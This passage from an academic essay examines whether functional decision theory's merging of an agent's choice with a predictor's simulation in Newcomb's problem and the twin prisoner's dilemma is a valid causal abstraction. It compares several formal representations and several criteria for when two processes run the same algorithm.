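1. *Every high-level state comes from some low-level state.* For any values of S, X, B and W, take the low-level state with the same S, B and W and with A and P both equal to X. The state map turns it into the required high-level state.
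2. *Some translation of contexts covers all the high-level contexts and makes the agreement condition hold.* Both models have one background variable, which settles the source code, so each context can translate into itself. The table below checks the agreement condition.
3. *The allowed high-level interventions are exactly the counterparts of the allowed low-level ones.* The empty intervention corresponds to itself. The states with (A,P) = (1,1) translate into exactly the states with X = 1, so the counterpart of (A,P) ← (1,1) is X ← 1. Likewise, (A,P) ← (2,2) becomes X ← 2. The high-level model therefore allows the empty intervention, X ← 1 and X ← 2.

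With two contexts and three interventions, there are six cases to check:

| Code in this context | Low-level intervention | Low-level result (S, A, P, B, W) | High-level intervention | High-level result (S, X, B, W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-boxing | none | 1, 1, 1, $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | none | 1, 1, $1,000,000, $1,000,000 |
| one-boxing | (A,P) ← (1,1) | 1, 1, 1, $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | X ← 1 | 1, 1, $1,000,000, $1,000,000 |
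| one-boxing | (A,P) ← (2,2) | 1, 2, 2, $0, $1,000 | X ← 2 | 1, 2, $0, $1,000 |
| two-boxing | none | 2, 2, 2, $0, $1,000 | none | 2, 2, $0, $1,000 |
| two-boxing | (A,P) ← (1,1) | 2, 1, 1, $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | X ← 1 | 2, 1, $1,000,000, $1,000,000 |
| two-boxing | (A,P) ← (2,2) | 2, 2, 2, $0, $1,000 | X ← 2 | 2, 2, $0, $1,000 |

In every row, the state map turns the low-level result into the high-level one. This holds for all four state maps, because none of these cases produces a mismatched pair.

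The merge now holds, and the merged variable gives the answer that functional decision theory is meant to give. Whichever code the agent has, X ← 1 pays $1,000,000 and X ← 2 pays $1,000, so an agent that ranks its options by intervening on X takes one box. The calculation doesn't require a function to differ from itself. In the third row, for example, the agent still has one-boxing code, and an outside influence makes both instances output 2.

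The two-valued merged model is a τ-abstraction of the Newcomb model relative to these three interventions. It is not a strong abstraction, because (A,P) ← (2,1), A ← 2 and several other interventions have high-level counterparts that do not match them. A constructive abstraction has to be strong, so the merged model is not constructive either, even though its clusters are disjoint.

Allowing only three interventions leaves the high-level model loosely constrained. Beckers and Halpern make this criticism of the older definition by Rubenstein and colleagues. In their example, two unrelated models each count as a transformation of the other, because the only allowed intervention is the empty one and each model has just one context with a probability above zero. The restricted merge has a milder version of the problem. For example, suppose that in the high-level model X determines the winnings,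 W, and W determines the content of the box, B. W is $1,000,000 if X = 1 and $1,000 if X = 2, and B is $1,000,000 if W is $1,000,000 and $0 otherwise. This model passes all six checks even though it reverses the causal order of B and W.

The modeler can add many more interventions to the list. Allowing B ← $0 is enough to rule out the backwards model. An agent with one-boxing code wins $0 if the box is emptied, but in the backwards model emptying the box doesn't change the winnings. The sensible high-level equations above pass this check, and they also pass for every other intervention that leaves A and P alone or sets both to the same value, whatever it does to S, B and W. That makes 135 of the 405 possible low-level interventions. These 135 correspond one to one to the high-level interventions, so the high-level model can keep all of its interventions. It still isn't a strong abstraction,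 because strong abstraction covers all 405 low-level interventions, each of which has a high-level counterpart.

The other 270 interventions set just one of A and P, or set them to different values. A few are harmless, such as setting both S and A to 1, which makes P equal 1 as well. A ← 1 is also harmless in the context with one-boxing code, but in the other context it makes the agent take one box while the simulation outputs 2. The list of allowed interventions is the same for every context, so the modeler has to exclude A ← 1 from both.

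Some published definitions reject the merge however short the list of allowed interventions is. Xia and Bareinboim use no such list and check the equations directly. If two low-level states have the same high-level translation, each cluster's equations must give the same high-level result for both. Suppose X copies P, and (2,1) translates to 1, as (1,1) does. Two states that differ only in which of these pairs they contain then have the same translation, but the equation for W returns B + $1,000 for the state with (2,1) and B for the state with (1,1). If (2,1) translates to 2 instead, it shares its translation with (2,2), and the equation for B gives different results for those two.

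Massidda and colleagues likewise require agreement at every setting of the variables, including settings that no context produces. They introduced this condition because, with soft interventions, a low-level intervention could otherwise have several high-level counterparts. They say their definition is equivalent to τ-abstraction when all interventions set variables to constants, but their appendix proves only that it implies τ-abstraction. The restricted merge looks like a counterexample to the converse, since it is a τ-abstraction but fails their condition at the mismatched settings. A defender of the merge therefore needs a definition of abstraction, such as τ-abstraction, that doesn't test the excluded interventions.

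### Contexts in which the simulation goes wrong

Excluding interventions is not enough, because the agreement condition has to hold in every context, and so far the model has had only two, one for each kind of code. Suppose the predictor's computer can also develop a fault that flips the simulation's output. A background variable F represents the fault, with F = 1 when it occurs and F = 0 otherwise. The equation for P then sets P = S if F = 0 and P to the other choice if F = 1.

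The merged and unmerged models can disagree even without any intervention. Suppose the agent has one-boxing code and there is a fault. In the unmerged model, the agent takes one box but the simulation outputs 2, so the box is empty and the agent wins $0. In the merged model, X = S = 1 and the agent wins $1,000,000.

The merge still fails if the high-level model also has a background variable for the fault, which lets its equation for W return $0 when the fault occurs. The reason is that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else. Suppose the state map sends (1,2) to 1. Then in the faulty context X is already 1 and the winnings are $0, so they must still be $0 under X ← 1. But the low-level intervention (A,P) ← (1,1) overrides the fault and makes the winnings $1,000,000. If the state map sends (1,2) to 2 instead, then X is already 2 and the winnings must still be $0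 under X ← 2, but (A,P) ← (2,2) makes them $1,000. Under either map, no high-level equations can match the low-level model both with and without the intervention.

Even a one-in-a-billion chance of the fault breaks the merge, because the agreement condition does not depend on how likely a context is. The predictor in Yudkowsky and Soares's version is right 99 per cent of the time, so a complete model of it includes contexts where it is wrong, and the exact merge fails in that model.

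The intervention P ← 2 and the fault can both produce (A,P) = (1,2), but the modeler excludes them in different ways. The model includes a list of allowed interventions, so a reader can see that P ← 2 is missing. It has no corresponding list of allowed contexts, so to exclude the fault, the modeler has to leave its variable out of the low-level model. A reader who sees only that model can't tell that anything is missing. The first version of the merge excluded the fault this way, by giving A and P the same equation and no background variables of their own.

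The low-level model can keep the fault if we disallow the empty intervention. The two remaining interventions, (A,P) ← (1,1) and (A,P) ← (2,2), override the fault, so the agreement condition holds in all four contexts. But the high-level model may then be wrong about what happens when nobody intervenes, including in the ordinary course of Newcomb's problem.

An example from Beckers and Halpern shows how much information this loses. They compare two models, each with two binary variables. In one, the second variable copies the first. In the other, the variables are independent, and the only allowed interventions set both to the same value. Under a definition looser than τ-abstraction, each model counts as a transformation of the other, although the variables are connected in only one of them. Synchronized interventions make the variables match whether or not they would have matched anyway.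 In the Newcomb merge, only the empty intervention tests whether A and P agree without being forced to, and the merge passes this test only if the model contains no context with a fault.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The derivation carries over to the twins with small changes. S is now the psychology they share, A is the agent's choice and P is the twin's, with 1 for "cooperate" and 2 for "defect". There is no box, and a new variable V records the twin's winnings. (A,P) ← (2,1) gives the agent $1,001,000 and the twin nothing, while X ← 1 gives each $1,000,000 and X ← 2 gives each $1,000. The two-valued merge fails for the same reason as before. It becomes a τ-abstraction if the modeler allows only the empty intervention and the two synchronized ones, and the agent then cooperates because X ← 1 pays more than X ← 2. The modeler must also exclude contexts in which the twins choose differently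 without any intervention, for example because one of them is tired and makes a mistake.

If the high-level model records only the twins' combined winnings, their symmetry reduces the number of values X needs from four to three. Mutual cooperation brings in $2,000,000 and mutual defection $2,000, while (2,1) and (1,2) both bring in $1,001,000, so X can be the number of twins who cooperate. This version is a constructive abstraction and needs no excluded interventions, but X = 1 means the twins have chosen differently, the case the two-valued merge had to leave out.

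## One merged variable, a shared cause or a shared mechanism

The two-valued merge works only if the modeler leaves out the interventions that make A and P differ. Most other ways to represent the link between the agent's choice and the simulation keep A and P as separate variables, as functional decision theory's own graphs do.

### A node for the algorithm's output

Yudkowsky adds a variable to the model instead of removing one. In his example, a calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are about to compute 678 × 987. Someone has inspected both machines transistor by transistor but hasn't done the multiplication, and knows only that the answer is 669186 or 669168, so gives each a probability of 50 per cent. In an ordinary causal model, knowing the full physical state of both machines makes their outputs independent, which implies a 25 per cent chance that Mongolia shows 669186 while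 Neptune shows 669168. Yet nobody who trusted the machines would pay even ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if this happens.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the result of the abstract calculation, with an arrow to each calculator's display. The node represents uncertainty about logic, not about the state of the machines, so someone who could see every logical consequence of their beliefs wouldn't need it. He denies that including the node commits him to the view that calculations exist in a Platonic realm. Each display still has physical causes, so a radiation strike can make one calculator show a wrong answer.

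For Newcomb's problem, let O be the output of the agent's algorithm. The equations for B and W stay the same, and the others become:

- O = S
- A = O
- P = O

The labels of S already specify which choice the code produces, so O doesn't improve any prediction in this model, but it adds an intervention. If the agent has one-boxing code, O ← 2 changes both A and P to 2, and the agent wins $1,000. A ← 2 still changes only A and pays $1,001,000, and P ← 2 still changes only P and pays $0.

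The model therefore still contains all the desynchronizing interventions, but functional decision theory doesn't use them. It compares O ← 1 with O ← 2. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between a type and its tokens, such as a word and its printed copies. A causal agent intervenes on a token, its own act, while a functional agent intervenes on the type. If this is right, functional decision theory may not need the merge, because it can do its calculation without a list of allowed interventions, in a model that also gives the right answer about what happens if someone tampers with the simulation.

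Using a shared parent, O, raises problems that merging the variables avoids. O is not a physical event, and O ← 2 again requires us to suppose, impossibly, that one-boxing code outputs 2. The model also still contains A ← 2, the intervention that two-boxers care about, which is well defined and pays more than either intervention on O. A functional decision theorist therefore has to explain why a decision sets O and not A. Yudkowsky and Soares's calculator argument is meant to explain this, but a two-boxer need not accept it.

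The model with O can also include the fault that broke the merge. P equals O unless the fault occurs, in which case P is the other choice. Unlike (A,P) ← (1,1) in the earlier merge, O ← 1 doesn't override the fault. If the agent has one-boxing code and the fault occurs, O is already 1, and the simulation still outputs 2.

This suggests a different merged variable, X, which copies O. The coarser model contains X, S, B, W and the background variable for the fault, but not A or P. If the modeler allows interventions on O but not on A or P, this model is a τ-abstraction of the model with O, even in the contexts with a fault. It is still not a strong abstraction, because A ← 2 changes the winnings but its counterpart in the coarser model is the empty intervention. But a variable for the algorithm's output can still be used under some errors that rule out a single variable for A and P together.

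### Intervening on the agent's code or policy

The forum post *Decision theory* lists three nodes that an agent might set when comparing its options, which are its action, its "innards" and the output of its algorithm. The innards are the physical circuitry between the agent's inputs and its acts. In Newcomb's problem they play the role of S, because the predictor examines them, so an agent that sets its innards takes one box without needing an abstract node. But in a prisoner's dilemma, this agent cooperates only if having cooperative innards would physically cause the other player to cooperate. An agent that sets its algorithm's output also cooperates with a player that runs the same algorithm but cannot scan the agent.

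A commenter on the post objects to the abstract node, arguing that calling two similar plants instances of one Platonic plant only confuses matters. The commenter says the same of processes in two heads, which we can compare directly. The merged variable X is consistent with this view because it stands only for two physical events.

MacDermott and colleagues represent the link with mechanism variables. Each ordinary variable in their graphs has a mechanism, a second variable that sets its probability distribution given its causes. The mechanism of a choice is the agent's decision rule, which is its policy when the agent has only one choice. In Newcomb's problem, the policy has arrows to the choice and to the predictor's mechanism, which has an arrow to the prediction. Setting the policy therefore changes both the choice and the prediction, while setting only the choice does not change the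 prediction.

The predictor's method physically depends on the agent's policy, so no special notion of causation is necessary here. A causal decision theorist who chose a policy in advance, rather than an individual act, would also take one box.

In the twin dilemma, by contrast, MacDermott and colleagues' physical and logical notions of causation give different graphs. In the physical graph, an arrow runs from the twins' shared source code to each twin's policy. An agent that sets its own policy cuts only the arrow into that policy and doesn't change its twin's, so even a causal agent that chooses policies defects. Setting the shared code would change both policies, but that code exists before either twin decides. The logical graph has an arrow from the agent's policy to its twin's, although nobody yet knows how an agent could learn such effects from experience.

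The arrow in the logical graph runs from the agent to the twin, but the twin could draw it the other way with equal justification. MacDermott and colleagues mention mutual causation as an alternative but choose to model the situation from one agent's perspective. The merged variable X and the output node O represent the twins symmetrically, so both twins can use the same graph.

### Keeping both variables under a constraint

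A modeler can also keep A and P as separate variables and require them to be equal. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) develops models for variables with a non-causal link, such as a weight in pounds and the same weight in kilograms. These models have equations and a set of permitted combinations of context and state. The possible results of an intervention are the permitted states that satisfy the remaining equations, and there may be one, several or none.

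One of their examples has a patient who gets heatstroke at 40 °C and two variables for the temperature, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit, linked by a constraint. The context makes the temperature 35 °C, which is 95 °F. If the modeler only sets the Fahrenheit variable to 104, the model has no solution, because the Celsius equation still gives 35 and the constraint rules out that combination. The modeler also has to *disconnect* the Celsius variable, which means deleting its equation and letting the constraint determine its value. The Celsius variable then becomes 40, and the patient gets heatstroke.

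The constraint A = P works the same way. If the agent has one-boxing code, the intervention A ← 2 has no solution, because P = S still sets P to 1 while the constraint requires P to be 2. Every statement about what would happen under this intervention is then vacuously true, including that the agent wins $1,001,000 and that it wins nothing. This problem is much like the one Schwarz raises about supposing mathematical falsehoods.

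A ← 2 has a solution if the modeler disconnects another variable, and the natural candidates are P and S. Either way, the constraint makes P equal 2, the box is empty and the agent wins $1,000. S remains 1 if the modeler disconnects P, but becomes 2 if the modeler disconnects S, since P = S still holds. Disconnecting P means supposing that the agent's code has a different output, and disconnecting S means supposing that the agent has different code. Both satisfy the constraint, so it can't determine which variable to disconnect.

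It is also doubtful that A = P is the same kind of constraint as a unit conversion. Nothing can be at 40 °C and 95 °F at once, but a technician could change the simulation's output without affecting the agent. Beckers and colleagues suggest treating the interventions that an abstraction disallows as interventions without solutions. They describe these intuitively as interventions that "are not meaningful or cannot be performed", and would like a more systematic account of which ones qualify. The constraint explicitly rules out interventions that give A and P different values, but a modeler still has to justify ruling them out.

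A constraint can be more flexible than the two-valued merge because it applies to combinations of context and state, so the modeler can require A = P only in contexts without a fault. The models in *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) also specify the interventions under which each constraint holds. A modeler could then require that A equals P unless someone intervenes on one of them, which is already true in the original model of Newcomb's problem. One-boxers and two-boxers can both accept this weaker constraint, but they disagree about whether A should still equal P when the agent considers a different choice.

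The table compares the representations for an agent with one-boxing or cooperative code. For the mechanism graphs, P is the twin's choice.

| Representation | Change both A and P to 2 | Change A to 2 and leave P alone | Can A and P differ by accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valued X, merging A and P | X ← 2 | cannot express it | no |
| Output node O | O ← 2 | A ← 2 | yes |
| Mechanisms, physical graph | set the shared code, or both policies | set the agent's policy, or A ← 2 | yes |
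| Mechanisms, logical graph | set the agent's policy | A ← 2 | yes |
| Constraint A = P | A ← 2 with P or S disconnected | no solution | only in contexts that the constraint exempts |

### When the agent can see the money

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent sees whether the million is in the box before choosing. P still affects B, but now B also affects A. This creates no cycle while A and P are separate, because the arrows run from P to B to A. If a single variable X replaces A and P, however, X affects B and B affects X.

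A cluster DAG is a causal graph with one node for each cluster of variables. One cluster has an arrow to another whenever any variable in the first has an arrow to any variable in the second. The original framework, by Anand, Ribeiro, Tian and Bareinboim (2023), allows a clustering only if the resulting graph has no cycles, a condition called partition admissibility. Putting A and P in one cluster violates this condition.

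The rules in *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* allow cycles between clusters, except those in which every cluster consists of a single variable. They therefore allow the cycle between {A, P} and B, since {A, P} has two members. *Note on the identification of total effect in Cluster-DAGs with cycles* (2025) gives a graphical test for when one can work out a total effect in such graphs. But these methods don't justify the merge, because they treat the cluster as a group of variables whose detailed graph has no cycle. The two-valued X is one variable, and computing it from its equation requires the value of B before B has one.

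To see what goes wrong, let π be the agent's policy, so that π(full) is its choice when it sees the million and π(empty) its choice when it doesn't. The merged equations are:

- X = π(B)
- B is full if X = 1, and empty if X = 2

These equations describe a predictor that fills the box if and only if the agent will actually take one box. An outcome is consistent if it satisfies both equations. There are four policies, and we can check each of them against a full and an empty box:

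- *Always one-box.* A full box is consistent, because the agent takes one box. An empty box is not, because the agent would still take one box and the predictor should have filled it. There is one consistent outcome.
- *Always two-box.* Only an empty box is consistent, so there is again one outcome.
- *One-box only if the box is full.* If the box is full, the agent takes one box, as predicted. If it is empty, the agent takes both, also as predicted. There are two consistent outcomes, one worth $1,000,000 and the other $1,000, and the equations don't determine which occurs.
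- *One-box only if the box is empty.* If the box is full, the agent takes both, so it should have been empty. If it is empty, the agent takes one, so it should have been full. There is no consistent outcome.

The agreement condition for abstraction compares one low-level state with one high-level state. It cannot apply in its usual form to the last two policies because they give the merged model two states and no states, respectively.

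The problem arises even without causal language. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the last policy also contradicts the purely statistical claim that the box is full in 99 per cent of cases where the agent takes one box and empty in 99 per cent of cases where it takes both. They mention one proposal that bans such policies by stipulation, which removes the contradiction but doesn't solve the problem of the policy with two consistent outcomes.

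### Merging the policy instead of the act

The alternative is to change what the predictor predicts. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the predictor fills the box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take one box *on seeing that both boxes are full*. A predictor that uses a simulation can show the simulated agent a full box and record its choice, whatever the real agent will see later. The equations for the prediction, the box and the choice are then P = π(full), B full if and only if P = 1, and A = π(B). They contain no loop, and every policy leads to exactly one outcome:

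| Policy | P | Box | A | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 1 | full | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | 2 | empty | 2 | $1,000 |
| One-box only if full | 1 | full | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| One-box only if empty | 2 | empty | 1 | $0 |

With the last policy, the simulated agent sees a full box and takes both, while the real agent sees an empty box and takes one. A and P therefore differ, so merging them would give the wrong result even with an exact simulation and no interventions or faults.

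The same thing can happen whenever two instances receive different inputs. Suppose twins run a program that reads their room number, cooperates if the number is odd and defects if it is even. In rooms 1 and 2 they act differently, although they run identical code and neither has made a mistake. Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, such as "multiply by 987", from a computation, such as 678 × 987, whose inputs are fixed. Only the computation is bound to give the same output each time. He therefore has the predictor play the simulated agent exactly the recording that the real agent hears.

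Where the inputs differ, the instances still share a policy, so the modeler should merge the two copies of the policy. Let π_A be the agent's copy and π_P the copy in the simulation. Merging them gives a variable Π with four values, one for each policy. Π affects B and A, but neither copy depends on the content of the box, so only the source code affects Π and the graph no longer has a loop.

Some interventions still have to be excluded. The two copies can be set in sixteen ways, and they match in only four. Setting the agent's copy to "always two-box" and the simulation's copy to "always one-box" fills the box, and the agent takes everything, for $1,001,000. No shared policy pays that amount, so no setting of Π can represent this intervention.

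Yudkowsky and Soares handle the transparent problem with a separate output node for each observation, one for π(full) and one for π(empty). The content of the box determines which node controls the act. An agent that sees a full box intervenes on π(full) and does not change π(empty). If it sets π(full) to 2, the box in its calculation is probably empty, even though the real agent sees a full one. They would prefer agents to choose whole policies, which makes a difference in some problems with several agents but not in this one.

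The merged policy doesn't guarantee one-boxing, because the choice also depends on whether the agent conditions on what it sees. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whatever the agent's policy, and the agent sees a full box. Taking one box then pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,001,000, so an agent that conditions on the full box prefers to take both, even though it is choosing a policy. An agent that doesn't condition prefers "one-box only if full" to always two-boxing, because the first policy pays $990,010 on average and the second pays $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues call this refusal to condition "updatelessness", and argue that it explains why a functional agent takes one box here, while the logical notion of causation explains why it cooperates with its twin.

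### Abstract and physical versions of an act in one graph

In MIRI's *Saving Time*, Scott Garrabrant hopes to remove such loops by putting an abstract version of a thing and its detailed version at different points in the causal order. In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of the agent's action would come before the boxes are filled, and the physical action would come after. Similarly, when two programs read each other's code and cooperate, an abstract proof that they cooperate would come before either program runs.

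Garrabrant complains that standard causal graphs, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, handle coarse variables badly. A coarse variable is usually a deterministic function of more detailed ones, and he says that the best parts of Pearl's theory don't work well with determinism. The function also suggests an arrow from the detailed action to the abstract one, but the abstract action is supposed to come first.

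Drawing a path from the abstract action to the physical one instead creates another difficulty, because a modeler can always add a second copy of the abstract action that is computed from the physical one. Garrabrant asks what then prevents the two copies from swapping roles.

Causal abstraction keeps coarse and detailed variables in separate models and links them with a state map instead of an arrow, which avoids the question of causal direction between them. Because the models are separate, it also cannot place an abstract action before the physical action in a single graph. Models with constraints can at least contain both levels. Beckers and colleagues note that a modeler can combine a detailed model with its abstraction by adding the state map as a constraint.

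The output node O comes closer to what Garrabrant wants, since it is an abstract version of the choice and precedes the box. But his question about copies applies to it too. Let O′ be a second copy, with the equation O′ = A. Without interventions, O and O′ always agree. Intervening on the copies themselves would distinguish them, because only O affects the prediction, but nobody can directly change an abstract output. Somebody could physically carry out A ← 2. If the agent has one-boxing code, this intervention changes O′ to 2 and leaves O at 1. A modeler who excludes A ← 2, as merging A and P requires, can no longer use it to tell which copy precedes the box.

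## Which physical processes count as running the same algorithm

So far the cluster has contained A and P because the predictor in the story runs an exact copy of the agent's source code. But a predictor might write its own program that behaves like the agent, and a twin's brain is at best a near copy. A modeler therefore needs a rule for which processes go into the cluster, and functional decision theory doesn't supply one. MIRI's summary of the theory refers to all instances of an algorithm, while *Cheating Death in Damascus* defines subjunctive dependence by implementations of the same mathematical function. Different algorithms can compute the same function, so the two wordings can give different clusters.

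Recognizing the same algorithm in a physical process can be much harder than comparing two programs. The discussion of *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals* mentions the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and can carry out any computation. If some pattern of cells happened to compute the agent's decision function, a functional agent would have to recognize it. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* avoids the hardest part of this problem by starting from a causal model that already identifies the agent, instead of from the atoms of the universe. The modeler still has to say which other parts of the model to group with the agent.

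There are at least four candidate criteria. Two processes might belong together because they run the same program text, because someone can prove that their outputs are equal, because they map inputs to outputs in the same way apart from the labels, or because their internal workings are correlated for a reason. The criteria disagree about some of these pairs:

- a program and an exact copy of it
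- a program and the same source code recompiled for a different machine
- two versions of an agent that rank their options and take the best, one using bubble sort (which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order) and one using quicksort (which splits the list around a chosen item and then sorts the parts)
- two calculators that differ only in that one reverses every minus sign
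- two unrelated programs that happen to give the same output

### The same program text

In *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, Slepnev writes Newcomb's problem as a short program, world(), that computes the agent's winnings. world() calls a second program, agent(), once to determine what goes in the opaque box and once to determine whether the agent also takes the $1,000. Since agent() has no inputs, both calls return the same number. The obvious criterion is to treat two calls as one causal variable when they call the same program.

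Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* gives an example in which an agent does badly by looking only for its own code. The predictor calls agent2() instead of agent(). The two programs give the same output but need not be alike in any other way. An agent that looks only for its own code would conclude that it controls its choice but not the prediction. It would return 2, which means taking both boxes, agent2() would also return 2, and the agent would get $1,000.

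Nesov also points out that the calls aren't essential to the problem, since a programmer can paste the agent's code into world() in place of each one. Nothing then marks the places the agent is supposed to control. He concludes that the agent should work out what depends on its choice from the definitions of itself and the world, and that the problem statement should not specify it. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, assume the agent is given a graph of the dependencies.

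Comparing programs by their text gives the right result for an exact copy, but for a recompiled program the result depends on whether the modeler compares the source code, which is the same, or the machine code, which is different. Renaming a variable also changes the source code without changing what the program does.

### Provably equal outputs

Slepnev's agent solves Nesov's version of the problem by looking for proofs. It works in three steps:

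1. Search for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u".
2. Find the statement with the largest u.
3. Return the corresponding a.

In the original program, there are short proofs that returning 1 implies winning $1,000,000 and that returning 2 implies winning $1,000. If the predictor runs agent2() instead, the agent must first prove that agent2() = agent(), and then the same two statements follow. The cluster therefore contains whatever the agent can prove equal to its own output. This is a concrete version of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed. Nesov describes it as a theory in which the agent infers for itself how outcomes depend on its decision.

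One of the two statements always has a false premise, because the agent returns only one number. Slepnev argues that the agent still can't prove anything it likes about the action it doesn't take, contrary to Schwarz's objection to supposing a mathematical falsehood. If the agent could derive a contradiction from agent() = 2, it could also prove that returning 2 yields an arbitrarily large sum. It would then return 2, making the premise true and its axioms inconsistent. An agent with consistent axioms therefore never finds such a proof, even though the supposition is contradictory.

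The argument depends on the agent not knowing its own output before it acts. But an outside observer with more computing power can run agent() and an unrelated program, see both return 1, and so prove the outputs equal. By this observer's standard, the cluster includes every program whose output matches the agent's by chance.

The agent itself handles chance matches better. Suppose the predictor fills the box according to an unrelated program, lucky(), that the agent can run. If lucky() returns 1, the agent can prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,001,000. It takes both, so its output differs from that of lucky(). If lucky() returns 2, taking one box pays nothing and taking both pays $1,000, so the agent again takes both, and the outputs match by chance. The agent does not treat the output of lucky() as its own in either case. This is the desired result, but it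 comes from a limit on what the agent can prove about itself. The relation between the two programs is the same for the agent and for the observer.

A limit on proof length can also lead an agent to treat two programs as different when it should treat them as the same. If no two options tie, bubble sort and quicksort both put the best option first. A proof of this exists, but the agent may not find it within its limit. If options do tie, the two versions of the agent could choose differently, because bubble sort leaves tied items in their original order and quicksort may not. A comment on Slepnev's post makes the general point that, with finite resources, it may be possible to prove things about one program that can't be proved about another program that computes the same function.

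Whether two choices are linked may depend on whose perspective we take. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* gives an example in which two people can each choose A or B. A predictor knows that each will choose A if told either "the other person will choose A" or "the other person will choose the same as you". It tells one person the first statement and the other person the second. Both statements are true, but the first person sees the other's choice as fixed, while the second sees it as following their own. A single model with a merged variable cannot represent this difference, because merging links the choices in both directions, so the two people would need different models.

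### The same behaviour under other labels

William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is any fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines two calculators that are identical except that one, from a foreign land, shows a minus sign exactly when the other doesn't. The foreign calculator might compute the sum and then output its negative, or it might run the same algorithm as ours in a land where people write positive numbers with a minus sign. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical processes, and that which algorithm each one runs depends on how we interpret its inputs and outputs. If so, even a predictor that simulates the agent runs the agent's algorithm only under some interpretations, and whether functional decision theory recommends taking one box or two depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

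Causal abstraction gives a partial answer. Suppose the simulation prints 2 when the agent's code one-boxes and 1 when it two-boxes. Call the printed symbol P′. The predictor knows about the reversal and fills the box if and only if P′ = 2. A modeler who wants to merge A and P′ into a two-valued X could pair the symbols in two ways:

| Pairing | X ← 1 | Winnings | X ← 2 | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
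| reversed | (A,P′) ← (1,2) | $1,000,000 | (A,P′) ← (2,1) | $1,000 |
| literal | (A,P′) ← (1,1) | $0 | (A,P′) ← (2,2) | $1,001,000 |

If nobody intervenes, an agent with one-boxing code produces (1,2) and wins $1,000,000. Under the literal pairing, the state map still has to translate (1,2) into either X = 1 or X = 2. Setting X to the value it already has must leave the winnings at $1,000,000, but X ← 1 changes them to $0 and X ← 2 changes them to $1,001,000. The literal pairing therefore fails the agreement condition. The reversed pairing satisfies it, with the same allowed interventions as before except for the changed labels.

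How the predictor uses the output determines which reading of the minus sign, or of the printed 2, works, so the modeler can't choose one freely. This argument depends on comparing the two models when nobody intervenes, because the literal pairing fails only then. It also assumes that the simulation is the right process to pair with the agent's choice, and MacAskill's doubt applies to that assumption too.

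A pragmatic variant of functional decision theory accepts that there may be no fact about whether the calculators run the same algorithm, and uses relabelling as its criterion instead. Let f be the function that gives one process's output for each input, and g the same for the other process. The two are isomorphic if there is an invertible relabelling φ of inputs and outputs such that

g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹

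This says that translating an input of g into f's labels, applying f, and translating the result back gives the same output as g. For the calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and adds or removes the minus sign. The relabelling need not cover every input, so two calculators can still match if one of them has an extra key. The agent then decides in four steps:

1. *Baseline.* Work out the action that causal decision theory recommends, and its expected utility.
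2. *Search.* Look for relabellings that probably link the agent's decision process to other processes in the world.
3. *Evaluate.* For each φ, find the f that gives the highest expected utility if adopting f also makes the other process compute φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹. Weight this by the probability that φ really holds, and assume the causal baseline for the rest.
4. *Adopt or default.* Use the relabelling that gives the highest expected utility, if it beats the baseline. If none does, take the causal action.

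In Newcomb's problem, suppose the opaque box is empty in the baseline, so two-boxing is worth $1,000. If the simulation matches the agent with probability p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and the agent takes one box once p exceeds 1 in 1,000. The search in step 2 relies on ordinary evidence that two processes do the same job, such as shared code, a good track record, randomized trials, or a determined but failed attempt to find an input on which they differ. Bubble sort and quicksort easily count as doing the same job, as do copies of a program on different machines, unless a hardware fault or a difference in timing makes the copies behave differently.

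The definition by itself is easy to satisfy. In Newcomb's problem, the agent and the simulation each have one input and two possible outputs. If f and g both return 1, φ can leave the labels unchanged, and if one returns 1 and the other 2, φ can swap them. Any two such processes are therefore isomorphic, including the agent's choice and a coin that landed heads last week. To rule out the coin, the modeler must fix φ in advance and check that it works for both one-boxing and two-boxing code. The simulation passes this test because it runs whatever code the agent has. A program that always returns 1 matches one-boxing code by chance and fails when the code changes.

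The pragmatic variant also requires evidence that the other process changes with the agent's decision, so it doesn't count a gene that merely correlates with two-boxing as a second instance of the agent. But forcing the agent to take both boxes doesn't change a simulation that has already run either, since A ← 2 leaves P unchanged. Evidence for a link must therefore come from changing the code before either instance runs. To use that evidence, the agent must already regard its decision as more like a change of code than like A ← 2. The procedure is a workable way to find the members of a cluster, but it presupposes an answer to the dispute over whether the agent should consider A ← 2.

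MacAskill also worries that if any mapping from physical states to computational states will do, most physical processes run many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to be isomorphic to the agent's algorithm, and supposing that the algorithm had a different output would then mean supposing a different economy. The pragmatic reply is that nobody has proposed such a mapping that an agent could understand and use to its advantage. That may be enough in practice, but it doesn't show that no such mapping exists. Functional decision theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares state it, would count the economy as running the algorithm whether or not the agent knew of the mapping.

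### Correlated internal workings

In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, Wentworth looks inside the two processes instead of comparing their outputs. He considers two instances of one agent, with the same source code and environment, whose choices jointly determine the outcome. He suspects that describing this situation leads to a conclusion similar to functional decision theory's, without any premise about how an agent ought to choose.

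He starts by observing that calling a running program an agent is already an abstraction. The program consists of loops, conditionals and arithmetic. When we call it an agent, we specify only that its output maximizes some objective given the input, and leave out how the program finds that output. So we can ask when this description is valid.

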